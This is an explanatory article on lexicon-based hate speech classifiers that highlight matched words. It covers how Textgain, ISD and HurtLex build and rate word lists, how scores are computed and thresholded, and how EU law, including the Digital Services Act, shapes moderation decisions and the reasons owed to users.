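# Keyword-highlighting classifiers for hate speech: why word-level explanations are used in high-stakes moderation and what they miss

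## What is a keyword-highlighting hate speech classifier?

A keyword-highlighting hate speech classifier is a program that scores a message by searching it for words and phrases from a prepared list, called a lexicon, and then highlights the matches as the reason for the score. Each entry in the lexicon has a severity rating and often a category, such as racism or sexism. Police and monitoring groups use these programs to find hateful posts in collections of messages too large for people to read.

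In an invented example, a post reads "They are parasites, all of them. Drive them out", and the lexicon gives high ratings to "parasites" and "drive them out". The program returns a score of 85 out of 100 and highlights those words in colour, so a reviewer can see in a second or two which words triggered it. In *Online anti-Semitism across platforms*, De Smedt (2021) presented a detector for anti-Semitic posts in English and German, covering dehumanising language, verbal aggression and conspiracy theories. He called it Explainable AI, the general name for methods that let people see why a program gave its output, and intended it "to support high-level decision making".

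A developer who highlights words in a message claims both that these words alone produced the score and that they are what makes the message hateful. For a lexicon classifier, the first claim is true by construction. Nothing in the program guarantees the second, since "parasites" might be tapeworms and "they" might be the landlords in a novel. People can easily mistake the truth of the first claim for evidence of the second, and the case for using word lists in serious decisions depends on how often the second is false.

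### Hate speech, toxicity and profanity

Hate speech has no single definition, but many researchers use a broad one from the United Nations, which *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts for its own detector. It defines hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This excludes an insult about someone's driving, but it can cover a sentence with no rude words, such as one saying that a man belongs in jail because he is a Muslim.

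EU criminal law covers much less. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, "defined by reference to race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin". Gender and sexual orientation are not on that list. The decision also covers some forms of condoning or denying genocide. States may choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. So a post that calls women stupid is hate speech under the UN definition but falls outside the EU offence. A slur in a private chat probably falls outside it too, because the offence requires public incitement.

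The legal definition may yet change. In its anti-racism strategy of January 2026, the European Commission still treated the 2008 decision as a key piece of criminal law, but said it was considering a law to harmonise the definitions of online hate offences. The Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026) reported in *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat* that by November the Commission had withdrawn its stalled plan to add hate speech and hate crime to the list of "EU crimes" and was considering a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred instead. When the definition changes, someone has to rate a lexicon's entries again.

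Many tools score toxicity rather than hate speech. The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that has run a free scoring service called Perspective API since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. A comment can therefore be toxic without targeting a protected group. Perspective gives separate scores for profanity, meaning swear words, and for attacks on identity. "The bloody bus is late" contains mild profanity but harms nobody. "You are an idiot and should stop posting" is toxic, but it contains no swearing and is not hate speech.

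Tools score toxicity even when their users are looking for hate speech, largely because it is convenient. Bortone and Pasta (2026), in *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*, argue that toxicity is easier to annotate, quantify and model, because an annotator can judge rudeness without knowing the history of discrimination against a group. They also see a drawback, because the concept of hate speech exists to protect people from subordination and exclusion, while the concept of toxicity exists to protect conversations from turning unpleasant. A tool built to detect toxicity may therefore rank a foul-mouthed quarrel between friends above a polite argument for deporting a minority.

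Toxicity and hate speech get confused in practice. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Some researchers used its toxicity score to measure toxicity, while others used its identity-attack score as a proxy for hate speech, usually acknowledging the gap. Others used the toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference. Monitoring bodies do something similar. The European Observatory of Online Hate's *FAQ* describes a word-list "toxicity score" next to the EU's legal definition of hate speech. A high score from a word-list tool means that the message contains words that raters found severe, but someone still has to judge whether anyone incited hatred.

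### From flag to decision

The operator picks a threshold, the score at which the program flags a message. Flagged messages go into a queue, usually for a human reviewer, who reads each one with its highlights and ideally the conversation around it. The reviewer compares the message with a rule, which may be a platform's terms of use or a criminal statute, and then decides whether to leave it up, remove it, attach a warning, or pass it to the police.

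A Hungarian monitoring project shows why people divide the work this way. Phiren Amenca's *CHAD monitoring report* (2023) describes its method as "semi-automatic". Software collected and filtered material from news portals, blogs and social media pages that the project partners had chosen in advance, and human experts did the rest. The project used software because its small staff could otherwise have read online content only at random. It still needed people to make the results accurate enough, since no fully automatic tool for Hungarian was good enough at the time.

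Some operators use classifier scores without having a moderator review the message. Jigsaw, for example, suggests that publishers use its scores to warn commenters about their own drafts or to let readers filter what they see. Liartis and colleagues complain that current systems often flag or remove posts without giving the user a justification, so people can neither understand nor contest the decision. Highlighting would at least show them which words to dispute.

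Reviewers can reject a wrong flag, but they don't see hateful posts that score below the threshold unless a user reports them. Highlighting words can't help reviewers catch the unreported ones.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this score does not measure severity, agreement among annotators or how common toxic messages are, so 0.7 does not mean "70 per cent hateful" or that seven in ten readers would object. Researchers nonetheless classify texts using ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them. The same threshold can also produce different results when Perspective is updated. When researchers rescored one well-known set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

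Once there is a threshold, every message is either flagged or not, and an evaluator can compare the flags with human judgements. Here are invented counts for 1,000 messages, of which 100 are hateful:

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 60 harmless messages the program flagged are false positives, and the 40 hateful messages it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are hateful, here 60 out of 120, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of hateful messages the program flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, because only the most severe matches remain, but it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

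F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the counts above, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a program cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall but very low precision. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on congressional tweets in which its best F1 at any threshold, against human judgements of political incivility, was 0.33. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but a police force that might open a case on a false positive has good reason to give precision more weight.

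Accuracy, the share of all messages that the program classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The program in the table has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but so would a program that never flags anything, because 900 of the 1,000 messages are harmless.

Precision also depends on how common hateful messages are. Suppose only 10 messages in 1,000 are hateful and the program, with the same lexicon and threshold, still catches 60 per cent of the hateful messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in fifteen. It flags 6 hateful messages and 66 harmless ones, so precision drops from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. A developer who reports precision on a test set that is half hateful therefore gives little indication of what share of the messages in a reviewer's queue will be hateful.

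### What an explanation can and cannot do

These numbers measure how often a program is right. The highlight is meant to help with individual cases, and how much it can help depends on how it is generated.

A lexicon classifier is an interpretable model, which means a person can follow its computation. Anyone with the message, the word list and the scoring rule can redo the sum by hand. Nobody can do this with a neural network, which computes its score from millions or billions of learned numbers. Developers who want highlights from a network usually run a second method that estimates how much each word contributed, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. The two kinds of highlights may look identical on screen, although the lexicon classifier's are a record of the computation and the network's are an estimate of it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin based her 2019 argument for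 interpretable models in high-stakes decisions on this difference.

An estimate can be wrong, so it matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches the reasons a person would give. Hartmann and colleagues recall an early test in which Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. A faithful highlight would presumably have fallen on "gay", which most people would find an absurd reason, and so it would have exposed the fault in the model. If a network scored the "parasites" post highly only because it names a minority, but a post-hoc method highlighted "parasites", a reviewer would accept the explanation and miss the fault. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is therefore worse than a faithful one that looks odd.

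A lexicon classifier's highlights are faithful as long as the display shows every match that counted. Their weakness is that they can explain a decision without justifying it. An explanation describes how the program reached its output, while a justification gives a reason why the decision is right under a rule. Liartis and colleagues give the example of the Greek word "αδελφή", which can mean "sister" or "nun" and is also a slur against gay men. A lexicon classifier with that entry would flag a post about somebody's sister and highlight the word, which would explain the flag completely and correctly but not justify it.

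A classifier can also flag the right post because of the wrong word. It may flag a post that calls for violence against a minority only because the post contains a mild swear word. The post should be removed, but the reason is the call for violence, which the highlighted word doesn't show. Under the EU offence, a prosecutor would have to show public incitement, intent and a protected group as the target. A highlighted word may be evidence for one of these, but it never proves all three.

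### Word lists in 2025 and 2026

Word lists are an old technique that is still in use. Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025), in *What's happening online as the European Commission tries to crack down*, reported for Euronews that the Observatory had analysed more than 2.5 million messages in 11 languages in May 2025, using scores from its lists. Commercial moderation services also offer lists, typically for swearing. According to its documentation, Moderation API has a profanity filter that returns the matched words, and the service recommends a separate toxicity classifier for insults without swear words, such as "You are a monkey".

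Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have taken over much of the rest. Liartis and colleagues count them among the state-of-the-art systems for detecting toxic language. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for Perspective, which is a learned model rather than a word list, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. When a user asked whether general LLMs could replace Perspective on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, the reply was a plain yes. Some newer models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take the moderation policy as written instructions along with the message. An operator can then ask for hate speech under a chosen definition rather than toxicity, though Hartmann and colleagues warn that this leaves the definition to whoever writes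 the instructions.

Some LLM systems also use word lists. Liartis and colleagues built vocabularies of 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries, each with a description of the term's offensive and harmless meanings. String matching finds candidate words, and an LLM then reads the message and decides whether the writer used each one in its offensive sense. In a pure lexicon classifier, the match alone would determine the score. A separate LLM check looks for messages that attack a group without using a listed term. In a human evaluation on tweets in the three languages, the combined system did better than LLMs alone, partly because the vocabularies cover rare expressions that a model may not recognise.

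## How does a word list produce a score and a highlight?

A pure lexicon classifier's score depends on which expressions people chose to list, how severe they rated each one, and how they decided to combine several ratings into a single number. Textgain, the Belgian company behind De Smedt's antisemitism detector, has described the first two decisions in some detail but has barely described the third.

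### Textgain's antisemitism lexicon

Textgain began in 2016 as a spin-off from the University of Antwerp, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2024). Its antisemitism lexicon contains more than 2,000 words and word combinations. De Smedt included Nazi vocabulary such as "Lügenpresse" (lying press), newer coinages such as "holocough", number codes such as "14/88", and terms from conspiracy theories such as "blood libel". Some entries are patterns, such as one that matches four phrases by joining "filthy" or "degenerate" to "Jew" or "Jewish".

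Two annotators rate each entry from 0 (neutral) to 4 (extremely toxic). There are also more than ten labels, including RIDICULE, DEHUMANIZATION, VIOLENCE and CONSPIRACY, and an entry can have any combination of them. Message scores run from 0 to 100.

A sister system shows how annotators use the scale. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, worked with Textgain on a lexicon for messages by Salafis, followers of a movement in Sunni Islam that wants to return to the practices of the first Muslims. ISD's *Methodological Appendix* (2021) gives examples for every rating:

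| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | America, soldiers |
| 1 | Tendentious or politicised | crusade, kill |
| 2 | Demeaning | hypocrite, foolishness |
| 3 | Demeaning and discriminatory | filthy capitalist, sodomy |
| 4 | Extremely demeaning and discriminatory | Jewish pigs, slave girls |

Entries with a rating of 0 are on the list because they help an analyst identify who or what a message is about. Each rating applies to the whole entry, so "dogs", which is ambiguous on its own, gets a 1 and "filthy dogs" gets a 4. A message that contains "filthy dogs" also contains "dogs", and ISD doesn't say whether the program keeps only the longest match or counts both.

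Matching also has to include spelling variants, because otherwise a writer could avoid a match by doubling a vowel. The ISD system treats "kaffeer", "kaffier" and "kafirs" as forms of "kaffir" (unbeliever), and variants like these expand about 5,000 expressions into more than 10,000 searchable forms.

The highlight is easy to produce because matching a list entry already locates where it begins and ends in the message, so the display only needs to colour the characters in between. But a reviewer can't tell from the colour alone whether the annotators gave a word a 1 or a 4.

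### The Observatory's scores and bands

Textgain also develops the AI in the European Observatory of Online Hate's monitoring tool, according to Hive Mind's *Against hate speech with AI*, an article on a community website. The tool covers the 24 official EU languages as well as Arabic and Russian. At least two native speakers reviewed each entry, and the European Observatory of Online Hate combined their opinions into a final rating, though its FAQ doesn't explain how. Messages get a score between 0 and 1, which the Observatory sorts into four bands:

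| Band | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0 |
| Low | 0 to 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| High | 0.8 to 1 |

"Safe" means that the program found no problematic words or phrases in the message. A message with an insult that isn't on the list is therefore also rated "safe" if it contains no other listed terms. The program also assigns each message the categories of the listed terms it contains. The category for violence and threats includes the names of all weapons, so a message that mentions a weapon can be placed there without threatening anyone.

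The medium band is three times as wide as the low and high bands, and it is easy to misread. The Observatory defined the bands for single messages, but Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz placed an average score, 0.22 for April 2025, in the medium category, where messages are toxic without being extreme. The average would also be 0.22 if three quarters of the messages scored 0 and the rest scored 0.88, even though none of them would be medium.

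The averages by topic need similar care. The European Observatory of Online Hate's *Monthly Report May 2025* (2025) gives an average score of 0.21 for all messages and 0.34 for antisemitism, the highest of any topic. The Observatory collects messages for that topic with the neutral keywords "jew", "jews" and "jewish". So 0.34 is the average score for messages that mention Jews on the platforms it monitors, including Gab and 4chan, which are popular with the far right. Many of those messages may not be antisemitic.

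ISD instead set its cut-off relative to its own collection. It took the average score of its nearly 3.5 million Salafi messages and added one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), which gave 30 out of 100. It counted anything above that as toxic, which was about 8 per cent of the material. In a collection of angrier messages the average would be higher, and a message that ISD called toxic might count as normal. The Observatory's bands are fixed, so a score of 0.25 is medium in any collection, whereas ISD counted 25 out of 100 as normal.

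Textgain may be moving away from word lists. In 2024 it won €250,000 and two million hours of supercomputer time in an EU competition, and The Next Web reported that Textgain would use them to build its own large language model for detecting hate speech.

### How entries get onto the list

The oldest way to build a word list is to ask people who know the subject. For the Salafi lexicon, the English and Arabic expressions came from two Islamic State magazines and Wikipedia articles on Salafism, and the German ones from manifestos on Telegram. Specialists can also add constructions with open slots, such as the one behind both "what the fuck" and "where the hell", which Rabe et al. (2025) want to include in the database of taboo language they are compiling. A plain list would need a separate entry for each version.

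Experts miss some words, especially slang that is a few months old, so developers also use statistics to find candidates. Textgain staff and university researchers studied eight collections of online messages in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues, 2018). They compared about 50,000 tweets by jihadists with 50,000 tweets about the Syrian crisis by news agencies, imams and others. The word "kuffar" (unbelievers) occurred about 1,500 times in the jihadist tweets and 25 times in the others.

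A chi-square test measures how far such counts are from those expected if the word were equally common in both sets, here about 762 each. If each occurrence is treated as a separate tweet, the statistic is roughly 1,450, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. About 98 per cent of the tweets with "kuffar" in these two sets came from jihadists. The percentage would be far lower on Twitter as a whole, where jihadists are rare.

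The test finds words that are typical of a group, whether or not they are hateful. The jihadist keywords in the study also include "brother" and "lion", and those from a forum for incels (men who blame women for their lack of sex) include "nerd" and "it", which is used there as a dehumanising way to refer to a woman. Putting "it" on a list without further conditions would flag a huge amount of ordinary English text, so a person still has to rate the candidates.

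Single words are often the wrong unit to score. According to the 2018 study, most words are harmless alone and become hateful in combination, so the study also counted which adjectives often come before which nouns. This found phrases such as "white devil", in which neither word would deserve a high rating by itself.

A third source of candidates is word embeddings. A program reads a large amount of text and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Words that occur in similar sentences get similar vectors, and developers commonly measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

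similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is close to 1 for words that people use in much the same way. A developer starts with a few known entries, looks up their nearest neighbours, and adds these to the list. In the 2018 study, De Smedt and colleagues used this method with vectors from German tweets to expand 100 hateful German words to 2,000. The method added "refutschies", a mocking form of "refugees" that few experts would have thought of. The expanded list had an F1 of 75 per cent. If precision and recall were both at that level, one flag in four would be wrong.

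Neighbours are related words rather than synonyms. In ISD's example, "kuffar" leads to "kufr" (unbelief) but also to "murtad" (apostate), which is a different accusation against different people. ISD therefore had experts rate the new words as well. A word's neighbours also depend on the text used to make the vectors. *Salvaging the Internet Hate Machine* (2020) started from a small expert list and repeatedly added neighbours, using vectors from 3.3 million posts on 4chan's politics board. The resulting list should be good at catching 4chan's slang, but it will also reflect 4chan's habits, and a word that is nearly always an insult on that board may be ordinary elsewhere.

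One can also take the words from messages that annotators have already marked up. Palomino, Grad and Bedwell (2021), in *GoldenWind at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, did this for a competition in which programs had to find the exact words that make a comment toxic. They collected all 1,287 words that annotators had marked in the competition's sample comments. These included "mistake", which somebody had marked in a comment calling Trump's election a mistake. They removed such words by hand if none of three public swear-word lists contained them, and added the words from those lists. The final list of 1,929 words had an F1 of 61 per cent on new comments. When they tried adding a larger public list of offensive words, F1 on the training comments fell from 64.3 to 61.3 per cent.

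### Two lexicons compared

HurtLex and a lexicon from Saarland University show how much the result depends on the starting point. Both are free to download and grew from a core of human judgements, HurtLex across languages and the Saarland list within English.

HurtLex is based on a list of more than 1,000 "words to hurt" that the Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. He sorted them into 17 categories, including ethnic slurs, animals, plants, professions, and crime. Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, looked up each word's senses in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia, and removed the irrelevant ones before translating the rest. "Finocchio", for instance, is the name of a Rome metro station, the word for fennel, and a slur for a gay man. Translating all three senses would have added the station's name and the word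 for fennel to the list in every other language.

Deciding which senses are offensive was hard. With three classes (not offensive, neutral, offensive), two experts agreed on 87.6 per cent of a sample of 200 senses. Bassignana and colleagues then split the neutral class to separate metaphorical insults from words that merely have negative connotations, such as "criminal". With these finer classes, two other experts agreed on only 61 per cent. The team published two versions of the list in 53 languages, a conservative one with only the offensive senses and an inclusive one that adds the metaphorical insults and the negative words.

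The inclusive version of HurtLex contains many ordinary words. In a collection of about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and minorities, 45 per cent contained a HurtLex word from the crime category. Words such as "ladro" (thief) and "terrorismo" became less frequent as the tweets became more aggressive or hateful, so a program that treated every match as a sign of hate would move the score in the wrong direction. HurtLex came with categories but no severity ratings, so anyone who wants a graded score has to add them.

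In *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues took 1,650 negative English words and asked five people whether each was abusive. They labelled a word abusive if at least four of the five said it was, which gave them 551 abusive words. They then trained a classifier to recognise abusive words from their vectors, their dictionary definitions, and patterns of use, such as how often a noun follows "called me a" on Twitter. The classifier produced a list of 2,989 abusive words from the negative words in Wiktionary.

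To test whether these extra clues helped, Wiegand and colleagues made another list of the same length using embeddings alone. They used each list to classify comments from four collections, always training on one collection and testing on another. The list with the extra clues had a higher average F1 on three of the four, including Wikipedia comments (72 per cent against 64), and was about one point behind on the fourth.

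The strict vote mattered at least as much. The 551 core words did better on all four collections than two existing lists that were about three times as long and included entries such as "bag", "Tim" and "yellow". This is probably the more useful finding for a highlighting tool, because a reviewer who sees "Tim" in red will stop trusting the highlights.

### From several ratings to one score

Suppose a message contains several entries. Let r1, r2 and so on up to rn be their ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that a 4 on Textgain's scale becomes 1 and a 2 becomes 0.5. Three simple rules turn them into a score:

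Maximum: score = max(r1, r2, …, rn)

Capped sum: score = min(1, r1 + r2 + … + rn)

Product rule: score = 1 − (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × … × (1 − rn)

The maximum uses only the highest rating. The capped sum adds all the ratings and stops at 1. The product rule comes from probability theory. If each rating were the probability that its word makes the message toxic, and those probabilities were independent, the score would be the probability that at least one word makes it toxic. Ratings are not probabilities, and hateful words tend to appear together, so this is only a convenient analogy. In practice, the product rule behaves like a sum that grows more slowly as it approaches 1.

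A developer could also take the plain average of the ratings, but then adding a mild insult to a message with a severe one lowers the score. Even adding a neutral entry with a rating of 0, such as "America", lowers it, although this doesn't change the scores from the other three rules.

Textgain's accounts of these systems don't give the rule for calculating the score. De Smedt writes that the score is "based on the words and word variations" in the message, and ISD uses similar wording. Both cite an earlier Textgain report on profanity, whose lexicon Palomino and colleagues mention among expert-made lists that are often not free. The Observatory's FAQ says its algorithm's measurements "can be explained from start to finish" but gives no formula either. The OECD's entry for *Grasp*, Textgain's open-source toolkit, describes general tools for training classifiers and explaining their output,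 but no toxicity score. An outsider therefore can't recalculate the score from a message and its highlights.

There are some clues to how Textgain combines word ratings into a score. Guhl (2022), in *Nuanced text analysis at scale*, writes for ISD that the Salafi system detects "which and how many" toxic terms a post contains and derives the score from that. Taken literally, this rules out using only the highest word rating, which would ignore the number of terms. De Smedt, Voué and colleagues (2021), in *A feast for trolls*, report that in a related Textgain dashboard a racist slur together with a threat usually gives a very high score. ISD also found that most of the toxic messages were long, which is expected if ratings accumulate but hard to reconcile with an average. This evidence fits a capped sum or a product rule, but other formulas would fit too, and Textgain may not use the same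 one everywhere.

At least one published rule is additive. One of the older lists that Wiegand and colleagues tested gives each word a weight, which they multiplied by the word's frequency in the comment. They then trained a classifier to learn how high the result had to be for a comment to count as abusive, rather than having an operator set the threshold.

### Message A: same highlight, different band

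Message A, the example used from here on, is "A horde of parasites is crossing the border". "Horde" and "parasites" are realistic entries, since the 2018 study lists "horde" among the collective nouns that stereotype immigrants and the German "parasiten" among dehumanising words. The ratings here are invented. Two annotators each give "horde" a 2, which becomes 0.5. One gives "parasites" a 3 and the other a 4, and the average of 3.5 becomes 0.875.

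The sum of the two ratings is 1.375, which the cap reduces to 1. The product rule gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.94. The table adds the Observatory's bands and shows what would happen if "horde" were not on the list:

| Rule | Score | Band | Score without "horde" |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Maximum | 0.875 | High | 0.875 |
| Capped sum | 1 | High | 0.875 |
| Product rule | 0.94 | High | 0.875 |
| Plain average | 0.69 | Medium | 0.875 |

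A reviewer would see the same two highlighted words under every rule, but message A scores high under three of the rules and medium under the average. An operator who flags messages scoring 0.9 or higher would see message A under the capped sum and the product rule, but not under the other two.

The last column shows that the meaning of the highlight on "horde" depends on the scoring rule. Under the capped sum and the product rule, the word raised the score. Under the maximum, it had no effect, so a display that colours every match would wrongly present it as a reason for the score. Under the average, it lowered the score from 0.875 to 0.69. A developer can avoid this problem by showing each word's rating and its effect on the total next to the colour, which takes almost no extra work in a system this simple.

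The rules differ even more for long messages. A rant with ten mild insults, each rated 0.25, scores 0.25 under the maximum and the average, 1 under the capped sum, and 0.94 under the product rule. The product-rule score matches message A's to two decimals. Whoever picks the formula is making a value judgment, perhaps without noticing, about whether ten mild insults are as bad as one "horde of parasites".

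When a tool ranks messages, the formula also determines which ones people see. *A feast for trolls* (De Smedt and colleagues) describes a dashboard that searched social media about every two minutes, kept the 2,000 most toxic messages in memory, and showed users a selection. Over a year and a half, it identified about 6 million toxic messages in English, and users replied to about 1,000. If the score were the highest word rating in a message, every message with even one top-rated entry would tie for first place, and the tool would have to break the tie by something other than severity. A sum without a cap would avoid most ties but favour long messages.

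When only one entry matches, all four rules give the same score, and the result depends on the entry's wording. The dashboard's lexicon contains the phrase "hordes of immigrants". If that were the only entry containing "horde", the program would match only "parasites" in message A, highlight that word and return 0.875.

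## What is at stake when a post is flagged, and what reasons are owed?

How much it matters whether message A scores 0.69 or 1 depends on how the score is used. The difference has almost no effect on a monthly average over 2.5 million messages. On a platform that removes everything above 0.9, it determines whether the post stays up, and in a police unit it may determine whether an officer looks up the author's name.

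### What a flag can lead to

When a monitoring body counts a post as toxic, nothing happens to the author, so there is no decision to appeal. Wrong matches still distort the published figure and may mislead policymakers.

Platforms can remove a post, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), examined decisions that the largest platforms reported to a public EU database, which opened in September 2023. About 93 per cent restricted the visibility of content, mostly by disabling or removing it, and 6.5 per cent restricted an account, usually by suspending it. More than half of the reports came from Google Shopping, so many of these cases were product images with advertising text rather than hateful posts. Fewer than one in a thousand visibility restrictions were demotions, which leave a post online but reduce its reach. The true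 share could be higher, because a user who can still post may never notice a demotion and so can't complain that the platform failed to report it.

A flag can also reach the police. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Police can also search for posts on their own. The European Observatory of Online Hate says in its FAQ that it processes data only on the instructions of controllers, "e.g. law enforcement agents". In data protection law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The FAQ doesn't describe any police case, but the same word lists could apparently be used both to calculate a monthly average and to investigate individuals. In an investigation, a single false positive can lead police to question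 an innocent person.

### A wrongful restriction and a missed threat

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted on X about criticism of an EU proposal against child sexual abuse. He objected that the proposal would mean scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find a small number of criminals. X's automated system for detecting child sexual exploitation flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X no longer suggested his account when others tried to mention him. He learned of the restriction from other users. Three months later X's lawyer told him which post had caused it and said that X had since found no violation.

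The Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that X had broken both its contract with Mekić and the Digital Services Act. He had claimed $1.87, his estimate of what he had paid for a service he didn't get. Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first damages award under the Act and the first ruling on its duty to give reasons for shadow banning. Shadow banning means reducing a user's reach without telling them. The court didn't explain how X's system worked, so it may not have used a word list. But a word list could easily make the same mistake, since Mekić named a crime to discuss a law against it.

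The opposite error, leaving hateful posts up, is far more common, at least on the one platform where researchers have measured it well. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that combined hate with violence were no more likely to be gone, and several that openly called for mass violence against protected groups were still up. Twitter could act on other rules, since scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. The difference for hateful tweets was below 3 points in every version of the analysis.

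An operator who raises the threshold to protect people like Mekić will miss more threats, and the people threatened bear the harm. The law requires a platform to give reasons to an author whose post it removes, even if the author doesn't ask, but the target of a missed post gets a decision only after reporting it.

### What a statement of reasons must contain

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that restricts a post, a payment or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement is due by the time the restriction begins, but only if the company has the user's contact details. Deceptive commercial content posted in bulk is exempt. Article 17 does not require a monitoring body that only counts posts to give reasons to the people who wrote them.

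The statement has six elements, although a given case normally needs only one of (d) and (e):

| Element | What the company must state | Does a highlight supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | No |
| (b) | The facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether somebody reported the post | In part: the passage relied on |
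| (c) | Any use of automated means to find the post or decide on it | No |
| (d) | For illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground | No |
| (e) | For a breach of terms, the contractual ground and why the content breaches it | No |
| (f) | How the user can challenge the decision | No |

Suppose a platform removes message A, "A horde of parasites is crossing the border", and sends the author the post with "horde" and "parasites" in red. The author can see which words counted against the post but not how the platform interpreted them. An adequate statement might read: "We have permanently removed your post throughout the EU because it calls migrants parasites. Our rule on hateful conduct forbids comparing people to animals because of their origin. Our software found the post and a moderator made the decision. You can appeal through this form."

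If the author was writing about ticks spreading north, this statement shows that the platform misread "parasites" as meaning migrants. Highlighting the words would not reveal that mistake. Adding a category label such as "dehumanisation" would bring the highlight a little closer to a reason, because it hints at the kind of rule involved. But the label is attached to the word's entry in the list, so it would be the same in a post about ticks.

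Article 17 also requires the information to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, and in particular to allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so companies decide how much detail to give. Courts can still find that a company has fallen short. The Amsterdam District Court went through X's messages to Mekić element by element. An automatic reply sent in October contained none of the required information, and the lawyer's letter in January left out the extent of the restriction and how to challenge it. X argued that such statements would be disproportionate, and the court replied that the number of messages on its platform was no excuse.

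### What platforms write in practice

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, took 25 statements from 25 platforms, had a language model code them and checked the results himself. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, even though the database has a field for this. On a stricter reading, it was 24. The one statement that passed both readings concerned a browser extension, removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. Another platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty".

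The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements come from one day, but larger counts show a similar pattern. Kaushal and colleagues found only two different entries in the facts field across all of Facebook's and Instagram's statements, one for content and one for accounts. The entry for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use". In 98.5 per cent of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative. Users may have received fuller explanations, since the public entries are not the messages sent to them. For example, the user's copy must explain how to appeal, but the database has no field for this.

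Two highlighted words would be a real improvement on Facebook's stock sentence. They would show the author which part of a long post led to the flag, and they take almost no effort to produce. But they would not identify the rule that was applied, which is nearly always one of the platform's own. In Kaushal and colleagues' data, 99.8 per cent of the statements cited a breach of terms and 0.2 per cent cited illegality.

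The database's categories do little to identify the rule. The same 17 categories apply to every kind of service, and Ranucci and colleagues note that every prohibited act also breaches the platform's terms. A platform can therefore accurately file a hateful post under either "illegal or harmful speech" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

### Complaints and error rates

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. It also covers people who reported a post that the platform left up. Software may make the original decision, but the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt unless their platform is very large. After complaining, a user can turn to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't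 bind either side, or to a court.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, put hate speech appeals at Meta at more than seven million a month. With that many cases, staff will be tempted to check only whether the highlighted word is in the post. Since the word is always there, no appeal handled this way could succeed.

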